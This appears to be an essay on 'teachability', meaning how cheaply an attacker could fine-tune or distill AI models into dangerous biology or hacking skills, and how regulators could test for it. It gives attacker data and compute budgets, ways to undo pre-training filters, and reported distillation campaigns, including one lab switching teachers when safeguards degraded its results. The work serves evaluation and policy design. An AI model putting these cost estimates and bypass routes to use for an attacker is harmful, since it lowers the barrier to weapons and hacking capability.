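Rathi and Radford measured that separately by fine-tuning each filtered model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They did the same with models that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning. At the largest size, undoing token removal took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing the unlearning, and undoing document removal took 1.5 times as many. These gaps are smaller than the "orders of magnitude" in Maiwald and colleagues' summary of the work.

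Larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pre-training compute, but they didn't necessarily need less data, because they were also pre-trained on more. Rathi and Radford gave each model roughly 20 pre-training tokens per weight, or about 1.2 billion tokens for the smallest and 36 billion for the largest. If the smallest model needed retraining on 10% as many tokens as it saw in pre-training, and the largest needed only 1%, the share would fall tenfold but the number of tokens would triple, from 120 million to 360 million.

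For the number of tokens to fall across this range, the share would have to fall at least 30-fold. Rathi and Radford report the trend only as a share, not in tokens, so their result doesn't establish that larger models needed less medical text. Maiwald and colleagues' result for protein models doesn't show whether larger models needed less data either, since their figure of 1.4 billion tokens is a single upper limit for all sizes.

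### How filtering can work better on models that learn faster

Filtering can hold larger models back more even if larger models also learn faster, because the two findings involve different comparisons. The first compares filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. An unfiltered model gets much better at medicine as it grows, because it has medical text to learn from, while a filtered model improves much less, so the gap between them widens. The second compares how fast filtered models of different sizes learn once someone gives them medical papers. Similarly, a brilliant student who has never opened a medical textbook is far behind an equally brilliant medical student, but may still learn medicine faster than a weaker student would.

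The target in this experiment also rises with model size, since each filtered model has to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size. An attacker usually needs a fixed level of skill, such as 50 correct answers out of 100. A large filtered model could reach that level long before it caught up with its unfiltered counterpart, so the amount of text needed to catch up may overstate how much an attacker needs, probably by more for larger models.

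Rathi and Radford warn that the trend in filtering could also reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in the prompt. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion weights.

### Learning facts

No model, however large, can work out an arbitrary fact, such as the result of an unpublished experiment. Someone has to supply the fact, and models are slow to memorise what they are given. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights were pre-trained on data that included invented facts. Their recall rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures.

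Larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted how often each fact appeared. For facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, a Llama-type model with 208 million weights chose the right answer 29.1% of the time, compared with 32.7% for one with 360 million weights. The three other designs also improved with size. For more common facts, the larger models had no consistent advantage.

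The design of the model mattered about as much as its size. The smaller Llama-type model did slightly better on rare facts than a GPT-2-type model with 70% more weights. Christoph and colleagues tested a narrow range of sizes, so their results can't show how much a hundredfold increase in size would help.

A model that needs fewer exposures to a fact saves an attacker less data than it seems to, because an attacker who has the fact once can easily repeat it in training as often as necessary, ideally in varied wording. The attacker still has to find the fact, unless a larger model can infer it from related knowledge.

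### Learning to reason

Reasoning seems to take far fewer examples. In early 2025, two projects greatly improved models' mathematics by fine-tuning them on small sets of worked solutions. s1 used 1,000 and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817. The LIMO model, built on a general model with 32 billion weights, scored 57.1% on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. An earlier model fine-tuned on about 100 times as many examples scored 6.5%. The LIMO model also improved on a range of other tests, so it had learned more than how to handle one kind of contest question.

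Ye and colleagues argue that the examples brought out reasoning ability that the model already had. They think the model learned the mathematics in pre-training, and the examples showed it how to use that knowledge by working through a problem at length. They point out that Llama 3's developers used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice as many as Llama 2 was trained on in total. They conclude that the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how good the examples are, rather than on how hard the task is.

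In the thesis *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026), who helped make s1, also treats its success as a sign that the ability was already latent. Rathi and Radford take a similar view of training after pre-training in general.

The opposing view is that the examples taught the model something. A set of 817 long solutions can contain millions of tokens, enough to demonstrate habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce a leading Chinese reasoning model, describes this kind of fine-tuning as a way for a model to learn from stronger models' reasoning. If the original model would never have reasoned that way on its own, the examples created at least part of the skill. As in the troubleshooting case, the scores don't show which view is correct. Both may be partly right, since a model could already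 know the mathematics and still have to learn the habits.

Selecting the small number of examples also took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used several strong models to discard the ones that were too easy. An attacker who had to repeat that selection would need a much larger budget than 817 examples suggests, but one who could download the finished set would not. According to the survey, many other projects got their results by increasing the number of examples, so using a small set is one of several approaches that work.

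Later work shows that size helps with this kind of learning too. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to mathematics with models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights. With the same number of distinct problems, larger models consistently did better. Above 32 billion weights, learning efficiency improved much less with size, which is another reason not to extend the earlier laws to today's largest models. The advantage of larger models fits either view of LIMO, because they could have more existing ability to unlock or could learn faster.

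### Facts and reasoning compared

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Barnett, 2024) provides the best direct comparison. Barnett fine-tuned versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved at 15 points in its pre-training, on five kinds of data. For each kind, Barnett estimated a "transfer gap", which is the part of the loss that fine-tuning could reduce but even unlimited pre-training could not.

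The gap was largest (2.57) for an encyclopedia of an invented universe, whose facts the model could not have seen before, and smallest (0.17) for recent mathematics papers. One would expect this if pre-training prepares a model well for new mathematics but can't supply new facts.

One weakness of the comparison is that predicting the text of a mathematics paper differs from solving a problem. Another is that a small gap can mean there is little to learn, which is how Barnett explains the low figure of 0.55 for the house cat genome. Barnett didn't vary model size, but suggests that larger models may have smaller gaps.

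Yang draws a similar contrast within one thesis. A thousand examples were enough for reasoning, but learning new knowledge from a small collection of documents remains "highly data-inefficient".

Most dangerous skills need both general reasoning and particular facts. Diagnosing a failed experiment, for example, takes reasoning that larger models may already have or may learn from a few examples, but it also takes facts about materials and equipment. If those facts are in ordinary textbooks, a larger model has probably learned them already, and B* could fall quickly as models grow. But if they exist only in one laboratory's notebooks, B* can't fall below the amount of text needed to state them.

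### What an attacker is likely to need as models grow

An attacker will probably need less data to reach a given level of skill with each larger generation of models, especially when the skill relies on knowledge that is already widespread. None of these studies gives a rate of decline that testers could apply to a dangerous skill, but many developers release the same model in several sizes, so testers can measure the rate by finding B* for each size.

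Suppose a version with 8 billion weights needs 3,360 examples to reach 50 correct answers on the troubleshooting test, and one with 70 billion needs 840. The larger version is 8.75 times the size and needs a quarter of the data. If that trend continued, a model with 700 billion weights would need about 190 examples. The specialist who can write 600 would then have more than enough, but the novice who can buy 20 would not. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a forecast based on the skill in question is much better than one based on results for Python.

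A larger model also takes more computing to train on each token. In this example, the model is ten times as large and needs about 4.4 times less data, so one training run takes more than twice as much computing. That would still be a small amount, but the attacker also needs enough chips to hold the model in memory. The attackers who gain most from larger models are therefore those who can already run them but have little data.

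It is also unclear which size to use in a forecast, because gpt-oss-120b uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token, while the laws for Python and translation come from models that use all of theirs. Models can also come to need less fine-tuning data without growing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, doubling the pre-training data cut the number of fine-tuning examples needed by more than half, so testers should measure B* again for a new model even if it is no larger than the last.

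## How far do other AI models cut the cost of training data?

In the earlier illustrative example, an attacker pays a specialist $50 for each training example. An AI model can write one for less than a cent. Model-written examples have worked well for skills such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They are less reliable for laboratory work, where checking an answer takes an expert or an experiment.

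### How a model makes training data

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Someone collects tasks and has the teacher answer them. A filter then removes bad answers, for instance by running each program the teacher wrote, and the student trains on the rest. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

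The simplest form copies only the teacher's answers, which is enough for translation because the answer contains most of what the student has to learn. In mathematics the answer may be a single number, so copying the teacher's reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens per problem, helps much more. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), companies typically hide their models' full reasoning from users, and other groups try to extract it.

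A teacher can also turn a small set of documents into a much larger one by restating the same facts in many ways. The documents supply the facts, so the teacher doesn't have to know them. In work included in Yang's thesis, a model expanded a collection of about 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After training on the expanded text, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 56% of questions about the originals correctly without consulting them, up from 39%. Training on the originals alone didn't help. Budgets that testers measure with raw documents, such as the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, may therefore be too high.

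Finally, the teacher can write problems along with automatic graders for them. The student learns from its own attempts, so it can surpass the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Z.ai using Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests. The teacher can also do the grading. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude score answers against lists of criteria and used the scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

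### What 5,000 examples cost

At $50 each, 5,000 expert-written examples cost $250,000 and take 2,500 hours. The $50 is an assumption, but it is close to the roughly $55 per question that WMDP cost ($200,000 for 3,668 questions and the accompanying data).

For the model-written version, suppose an attacker runs gpt-oss-120b on a rented H100, where it works on many tasks at once and writes 1,000 tokens a second in total. It attempts each task four times, using 2,500 tokens per attempt including its reasoning, and the attacker keeps one attempt per task. The 5,000 examples then take 50 million tokens and about 14 hours, which costs $41 at the late November rental price of $2.95 an hour. A stronger closed model at an assumed $50 per million tokens would cost $2,500, or 50 cents per example.

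Someone still has to check the examples. If a specialist at $100 an hour needs ten minutes for each, checking costs far more than writing:

| Method | Writing | Checking | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists write all 5,000 | $250,000 | Not counted | $50 |
| Model writes, program checks | $41 | Close to zero | Under 1 cent |
| Model writes, specialist checks 250 | $41 | $4,200 | 85 cents |
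| Model writes, specialist checks all 5,000 | $41 | $83,000 | $17 |

Checking 250 examples is enough to estimate the share of errors to within about 5 percentage points, but the errors in the other 4,750 remain. If the specialist checks every example and rejects a fifth, the model has to write 6,250 to leave 5,000, and the checking costs $104,000. So the cost falls by a factor of anywhere from two or three to several thousand, depending on how the attacker checks the answers.

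### Evidence from mathematics

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the best-known demonstration in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with model-written solutions that had passed a correctness check, and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, one of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model scored 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

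LIMO reached 57.1% with a model of the same size and 817 examples, so using nearly 1,000 times as many examples added only about 15 points. At $50 each, 800,000 examples written by specialists would cost $40 million, which hardly anyone would pay. At the rate of $41 per 5,000 examples, a model could write them for about $6,600, though R1 is larger than gpt-oss-120b and costs more to run. Cheap data therefore makes inefficient training practical. As with LIMO, the examples may have partly elicited reasoning that the student models could already do.

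Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025) describes a more effective variant, in which the student attempts each problem and the teacher scores the attempt. This raised an 8-billion-parameter student's AIME score from 55.0%, which it had reached by copying, to 74.4%, with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning took. The scores are usually based on the probability that the teacher assigns to each of the student's tokens. These probabilities are easy to get from an open-weight teacher, but most companies don't provide them for closed models.

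### What companies reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and a response. Its September figures are much higher:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
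| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Other American organisations made similar accusations. Google reported that commercially motivated groups were prompting its Gemini model thousands of times to copy it, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. In the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls DeepSeek's publicly quoted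 training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. A teachability estimate that counts only computing also leaves out such data.

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, disputes Anthropic's motives. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned Global Times, he calls the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and says distillation is a widely used technique. Anthropic does have an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and cites the copying as a reason to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

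Even if the counts are accurate, they don't show how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the performance gain as the core question, and nobody has published a comparison of one of these models with a version trained without the copied data. An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June went into cleaning up data that Z.ai had already copied.

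These companies were also trying to improve general-purpose models, which takes far more data than teaching a single skill. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 3,000 times the 50 million tokens in the 5,000-example case. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no scores.

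There is less published evidence about hazardous skills. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa et al., 2026) found that training on a stronger model's harmless outputs closed about 40% of a measured gap in a hazardous skill.

Anthropic reports that, before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai had another American company's leading model solve hacking exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. According to Ruberry, Anthropic has since warned that GLM-5.3 rivals its Claude Mythos model at hacking. The copying may have contributed to GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but better pre-training or Z.ai's own reinforcement learning could also explain it.

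### Two failures

However, OpenAI did not improve gpt-oss-120b's scores by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's successful hacking runs, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Having gpt-oss reword each message first, so that the training text would be closer to what it would write itself, did not improve them either.

o3 may have had little to teach gpt-oss. On the professional challenges, it scored only 3 percentage points above the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained for hacking. The copied runs also came from high school and uncategorised challenges, so they may not have included the methods that harder challenges require. The result is therefore weak evidence about what gpt-oss could have learned from a much better hacker, such as one of the leading models of late 2026.

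The protocol-debugging data that OpenAI made with o3 didn't bring gpt-oss up to expert level either. The researchers say that collecting data for the most advanced skills requires domain experts to curate it carefully, a need that a teacher model does not remove.

The other failure is the false biology text in *Deep Ignorance*, which often raised the scores the researchers hoped to lower. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of a collection of biology papers. One contained changes a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other altered the text radically and kept referring to school-level cell biology. Training on these documents seemed to slow later retraining slightly, but the researchers found no compelling evidence that it improved on filtering alone.

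Besides the shortcuts that such text may teach, the researchers suspect that the writing method was at fault. Claude rewrote each document separately, so the false claims probably didn't form a coherent picture that the model could learn to treat as true. This would be less of a problem for an attacker who wants to teach true facts, because true statements are consistent with one another even when a model writes them separately.

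### What limits the method

A teacher can't reliably demonstrate a skill it lacks. If it solves a problem in 10% of attempts and a program can check the answers, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one correct example (1 − 0.9²⁰). Without that check, 90% of the examples would be wrong. The attacker can get around this by giving the teacher documents that contain the answers, or by starting from something correct and having the teacher introduce an error.

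Filters also miss errors. Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 troubleshooting questions and gets 700 right, and a second model checks the answers. If the checker accepts 90% of the right answers and catches 80% of the wrong ones, it passes 630 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so about 9% of the training set is wrong. A checker with the same knowledge gaps as the teacher might catch only 20% of the wrong answers, which would raise the share of errors to about 28%, and a novice would have no way to notice them.

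Refusals make some teachers less useful. Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards degraded the results. Anthropic says Z.ai employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Strong safeguards on one model therefore protect its skills, but an attacker can use the next best teacher instead. Safeguards on open-weight teachers are little obstacle because users can remove them.

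But an attacker who can run an open-weight teacher that already has the dangerous skill can usually use it directly instead of training a student, so releasing the student adds little risk. Distillation matters more when the teacher is a closed model whose developer monitors requests, or when it is too large for the attacker to run for long. For example, a small group might rent enough chips to collect examples from a teacher as large as Kimi K3, then train and use a much smaller student. Distillation also matters when the teacher lacks the skill but can help produce the data, for instance by rewriting documents or setting problems.

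Physical work has no cheap grader, because if a model alters a step in a laboratory protocol, confirming that the change would ruin the result may take an experiment. At an illustrative $50 per experiment, testing 5,000 altered protocols would cost $250,000, as much as having specialists write the examples. An attacker could skip the tests and accept more errors, but the student model might then learn to give convincing explanations for failures that would never happen.

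### Adding a teacher to the data budget

An estimate based on experts' wages may therefore understate an attacker's data budget. The lone specialist in the troubleshooting case could write 600 examples in 300 hours. In the same time, that person could check 1,800 model-written examples at ten minutes each and keep 1,440 after rejecting a fifth. If these are as good as expert-written ones, the specialist has well over the 840 needed to reach the required 50 correct answers, even though the testers had classed this attacker as borderline.

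The novice has $1,000, which buys 20 examples from specialists. Suppose unchecked model-written examples are worse, and it takes 5,000 of them to reach the same score. The novice could still make them for $41. But if errors in the examples keep the student's score from rising above 45, making more examples won't help, and the novice is no better off than before.

Testers can find out which of these is true by measuring B* twice, once with expert-written examples and once with examples from the best teacher the attacker could use. That teacher may differ between attackers. A novice may have only open-weight models that fit on a rented chip, while an organised group might also get answers from a closed model until its developer bans the group's accounts.

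The estimate should include the teacher's name and the date, because a better teacher can lower B* even if the student hasn't changed. Attackers may switch to a new teacher quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

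## What do laws say about models that can be retrained, and what would a teachability test change?

A regulator can judge a model as its developer releases it, or as it could be after an attacker retrains it. Several official texts take the second approach, at least in part, but they don't specify how much data, money and expertise to assume the attacker has. A rule based on teachability would have to specify all three. It would also change how regulators treat open weights, fine-tuning services and people who modify models.

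### Federal guidance in the United States

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, and models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. One of its examples was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire biological weapons. This wording covers modifications that unlock a skill as well as those that teach it, whether or not the developer has added safeguards. But the order had no measure of "easily". Almost anyone can easily teach a model a skill that takes 20 examples, but if it takes 2,000 expert-written ones, the task is easy only for an organisation.

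President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His administration's 2026 order on advanced AI sets up voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, also uses the 2023 definition in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), its second draft of voluntary guidelines. The draft advises developers to list likely attackers before training a model and to use fine-tuning when testing it. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, developers should allow for the difference when they interpret the results. They can also compensate for a weak test team by giving it extra access to the model or an easier version of the task. Developers following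 the draft would therefore assess what a model could become after modification, but the draft sets no budget for that modification, because each developer chooses which attackers to consider.

Another US agency, NTIA, has urged the federal government to set criteria for which models need testing before anyone makes their weights widely available.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models have "systemic risk", and companies can follow a Code of Practice to comply. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, a company's efforts to elicit a model's capabilities should match those of the relevant misuse actors, and the appendix lists fine-tuning as one technique. This is close to a teachability test because it concerns what an attacker could get out of the model. But the Code doesn't specify how much those actors can spend, so two companies could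 test similar models on very different budgets.

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

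Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. These thresholds resemble budgets, but they determine who has legal duties, not how hard testers should try. They also apply to modified models that already exist, not to ones an attacker might make.

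### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have gone further. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. It required developers to describe, before training such a model, how they would test it and its "derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions. The description had to address the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, new tools and the removal of safeguards.

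SB 1047 therefore took into account what a model could be retrained to do, although it didn't specify the attacker's budget. It did limit the original developer's responsibility for retraining. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one of these models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations became the developer of a new model, with its own duties. According to thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier version set the threshold at 25% of the computing used to train the original model.

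The bill's final wording on cheaper fine-tuning was unclear. Taken literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out almost any fine-tuning that criminals or lone specialists could afford. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because the duty to test for later modifications had no minimum cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court had to interpret the wording.

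A year later, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It also applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds and tests themselves.

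SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify, so a developer that publishes weights arguably has to consider what people will do with them. But the law doesn't require a fine-tuning test or set a data budget for one, so a developer can comply by assessing the model as released.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely. An earlier version would have required developers to describe how they tested whether modifying a model could increase the risk of critical harm. The final law has no such requirement and states no budget. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and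 incident reporting for the most advanced models.

### Bills before Congress

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more proposals made by early December, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment, while the other two would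 rely on independent organisations.

Hashim and colleagues mention neither fine-tuning nor a budget for attackers in any of the three. If testers examine only the model as the company plans to release it, a regulator with the power to block releases won't stop an open-weight model that is harmless at first but easy to retrain. The regulator could fix this by specifying a fine-tuning test in its evaluation standards.

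### How little computing retraining takes

The legal thresholds for computing are far above what harmful retraining needs. The costs below assume $2.95 per H100-hour and 40% of the chip's peak speed, as in the earlier estimates:

| Training run or legal threshold | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attack on a filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | $26 |
| A billion tokens on a 70-billion-weight model | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | $860 |
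| EU fallback threshold, ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | $68,000 |
| EU fallback threshold, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.8 million |
| SB 1047 threshold for a fine-tuned model | 3 × 10²⁵ | $61 million |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act threshold for a model | 10²⁶ | $205 million |

Someone retraining a 70-billion-weight model would need almost 8 trillion tokens to reach the EU's fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk. That is about 26,000 times as many tokens as one of the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* uses, counting both passes through its text.

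The main EU test, set at a third of the computing used to train the original model, has a similar gap. For gpt-oss-120b, that threshold is 700,000 H100-hours, or about $2.1 million. The 305-million-token attack would take about 6.5 H100-hours on that model, less than 1/100,000 of the threshold. Even an attacker who spent $1 million on computing, the low end of the budget OpenAI assumed in its worst-case study, would stay below it.

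The EU threshold may still serve its purpose, which is to decide when a modifier takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach it at present. One reason it gives for a high threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the model's systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should include them in its assessment. If so, the original provider is responsible for retraining that takes little compute, but this only helps if the provider tests for it.

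Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the amount of computing doesn't distinguish harmful retraining from harmless retraining. Fine-tuning a model on a million tokens of customer service conversations takes as many operations as fine-tuning it on a million tokens about failed virology experiments. A threshold of $100 would place duties on many small businesses and hobbyists and still miss the $26 attack.

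Checks on people who rent computing have the same weakness. SB 1047 would have made operators of large data centres identify customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. A customer who needs 292 H100-hours for a billion tokens would buy far less than that.

### What a teachability rule would contain

A regulator needs five elements to turn teachability into a rule. The middle column gives an illustrative version for the troubleshooting case:

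| Element | Illustrative rule | Closest existing wording |
|---|---|---|
| A named attacker | A lone specialist who can use published training programs | NIST draft: developers list likely attackers |
| A stated budget | 300 hours of the specialist's time, $10,000, public data and any open-weight teacher | EU Code: match the relevant misuse actors |
| A required score | 50 of 100 unseen questions | SB 53 and RAISE Act: developers set their own thresholds |
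| A safety margin | Testers get more hours than the attacker | NIST draft: allow for attackers who can put in more effort |
| A date for retesting | Six months later, or sooner if training methods change | SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE Act: yearly reviews |

The regulator should choose the attacker that the rule assumes, because a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose a weak attacker. The regulator may need to choose several, since a rule written for a lone specialist doesn't account for what a criminal group could do. It should also state which attackers the rule leaves out. For example, it might exclude states because they have enough expertise to manage without the model.

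The rule should set the budget in time, money and access rather than in number of examples. A limit of 600 examples is based on the specialist writing each one by hand, and it became too low once AI models could write drafts for the specialist to check. A limit of 300 hours lets testers use whatever method works best, so the rule doesn't need rewriting when a better one appears.

With a fixed data budget, testers only have to check whether the model reaches the required score. They don't have to find B*, the smallest budget that is enough to reach it. A single budget takes fewer training runs than a full learning curve and gives the regulator a clear pass or fail. But a pass doesn't show how close the model came to the required score, so testers should also record the score it got.

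The required score should allow for chance. To be 95% confident that a model's true level is below 50% on a 100-question test, testers would need a score of 41% or lower. With 400 questions, 45% would be low enough. The regulator should set the score before testing and publish it, which would avoid the problem METR had with OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds for biology. It should also require a related task that the model hasn't practised.

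### Setting the margin

The margin has to cover mistakes by the testers and progress by attackers before the next test. Suppose the regulator doubles the budget to cover the testers' mistakes and assumes that the effort needed to teach a skill halves every year. For a hosted model retested after six months, the testers would get 300 × 2 × 1.41, or about 850 hours.

An open-weight model needs a larger margin because nobody can withdraw it. The effort needed to teach it could fall by a factor of 32 over five years, so a margin meant to last that long would give the testers 300 × 2 × 32, or 19,200 hours. A model that takes 2,500 hours to teach would pass as a hosted model but fail as an open-weight one.

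Five years may be too long. If other open-weight models become easier to teach after two years, the margin only has to last that long, and the testers would get 2,400 hours. The same model would narrowly pass. The decision depends on a forecast of how fast other open-weight models will improve. The regulator should publish that forecast so that others can challenge it.

Doubling the budget may not be enough to allow for testers' mistakes, given how far safeguard designers have overestimated their own defences. A regulator could start with a multiplier larger than two and reduce it if independent teams keep getting similar results.

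A yearly review like those in the state laws would be too infrequent for this purpose. The rule could require new tests on fixed dates and also whenever a much better teacher model comes out or someone publishes a large data set on the subject. For an open-weight model, a bad result would come too late to prevent the release, but hosting sites and public health agencies would learn from it what to prepare for.

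### Open weights and hosted models

A teachability rule would be stricter for open-weight models even without the longer margin, because skills that someone would have to teach the model would always count. For a hosted model, those skills would count only if an attacker could steal the weights or use a fine-tuning service.

The EU AI Act currently exempts providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence from writing technical documentation for regulators and other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Judging by its chip-hours, gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10²⁴, and it would fall below the threshold even if the chips had run at full speed. The European Commission can still designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, and a sensible one would be how little training the model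 needs to learn a dangerous skill.

The rule would also give developers a reason to filter hazardous text out of pre-training data. If regulators test a model only as released, developers gain no more from filtering than from training the model to refuse, since both lower the score. But fine-tuning undoes filtering much more slowly than it removes refusals, so only the filtered model would have much chance of passing a teachability test. A developer might filter too much and leave the model poor at ordinary biology, so regulators should check how much filtering reduces the model's usefulness to legitimate users.

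For hosted models, the rule would make theft more important. A company could show that its model is safe while the weights are secure, and also report which attackers could teach it a dangerous skill if they stole the weights. If those attackers included an organised criminal group, the company would need security good enough to stop such a group. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly says that a developer relying on secrecy to prevent misuse should train the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but they don't have to match that security to what a thief could teach the model.

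### Fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes its closed model for customers has more control than the publisher of an open-weight model. It can check who the customers are, inspect their data and test each trained copy before the customer can use it. The European Commission notes that when someone fine-tunes a model through a company's service, who controls the weights may help decide whether the company or the customer counts as the modifier. In most such services the company keeps the weights, which is a reason to give it at least part of the responsibility.

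Inspecting the data is useful but unreliable, because harmless examples from a related field might also teach a dangerous skill. The company could catch such cases by automatically running the required test on every trained copy and holding back any that reach the score.

The company could also cap training data, limiting each copy to 400 examples if 840 are enough to teach a skill. A customer couldn't avoid the limit by opening several accounts, since each account would train a separate copy and the customer couldn't merge them without the weights. But the cap would also stop a translation business that needs 5,000 examples for a harmless purpose. The company could make exceptions for customers whose identity and data it has checked.

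### Hazardous data sets

If good data is the scarcest thing an attacker needs, restricting the data could prevent more harm than restricting computing power. SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate developers and their models, not data sets that others compile. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests, however, that sites hosting models and data sets adopt terms of service that prohibit misuse and monitor for violations.

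Any restrictions on training data should be narrow. Removing published papers would harm science, and copies would still circulate. The greater danger is in material that experts have turned into good training examples, such as thousands of worked diagnoses of failed experiments with dangerous agents. Holders of such a set could share it only with researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked. The restrictions would also apply to the safety testers' own examples, which are hazardous for the same reason. As AI models get better at writing training data, restrictions would increasingly protect only knowledge that no available model has yet.

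### Dividing responsibility
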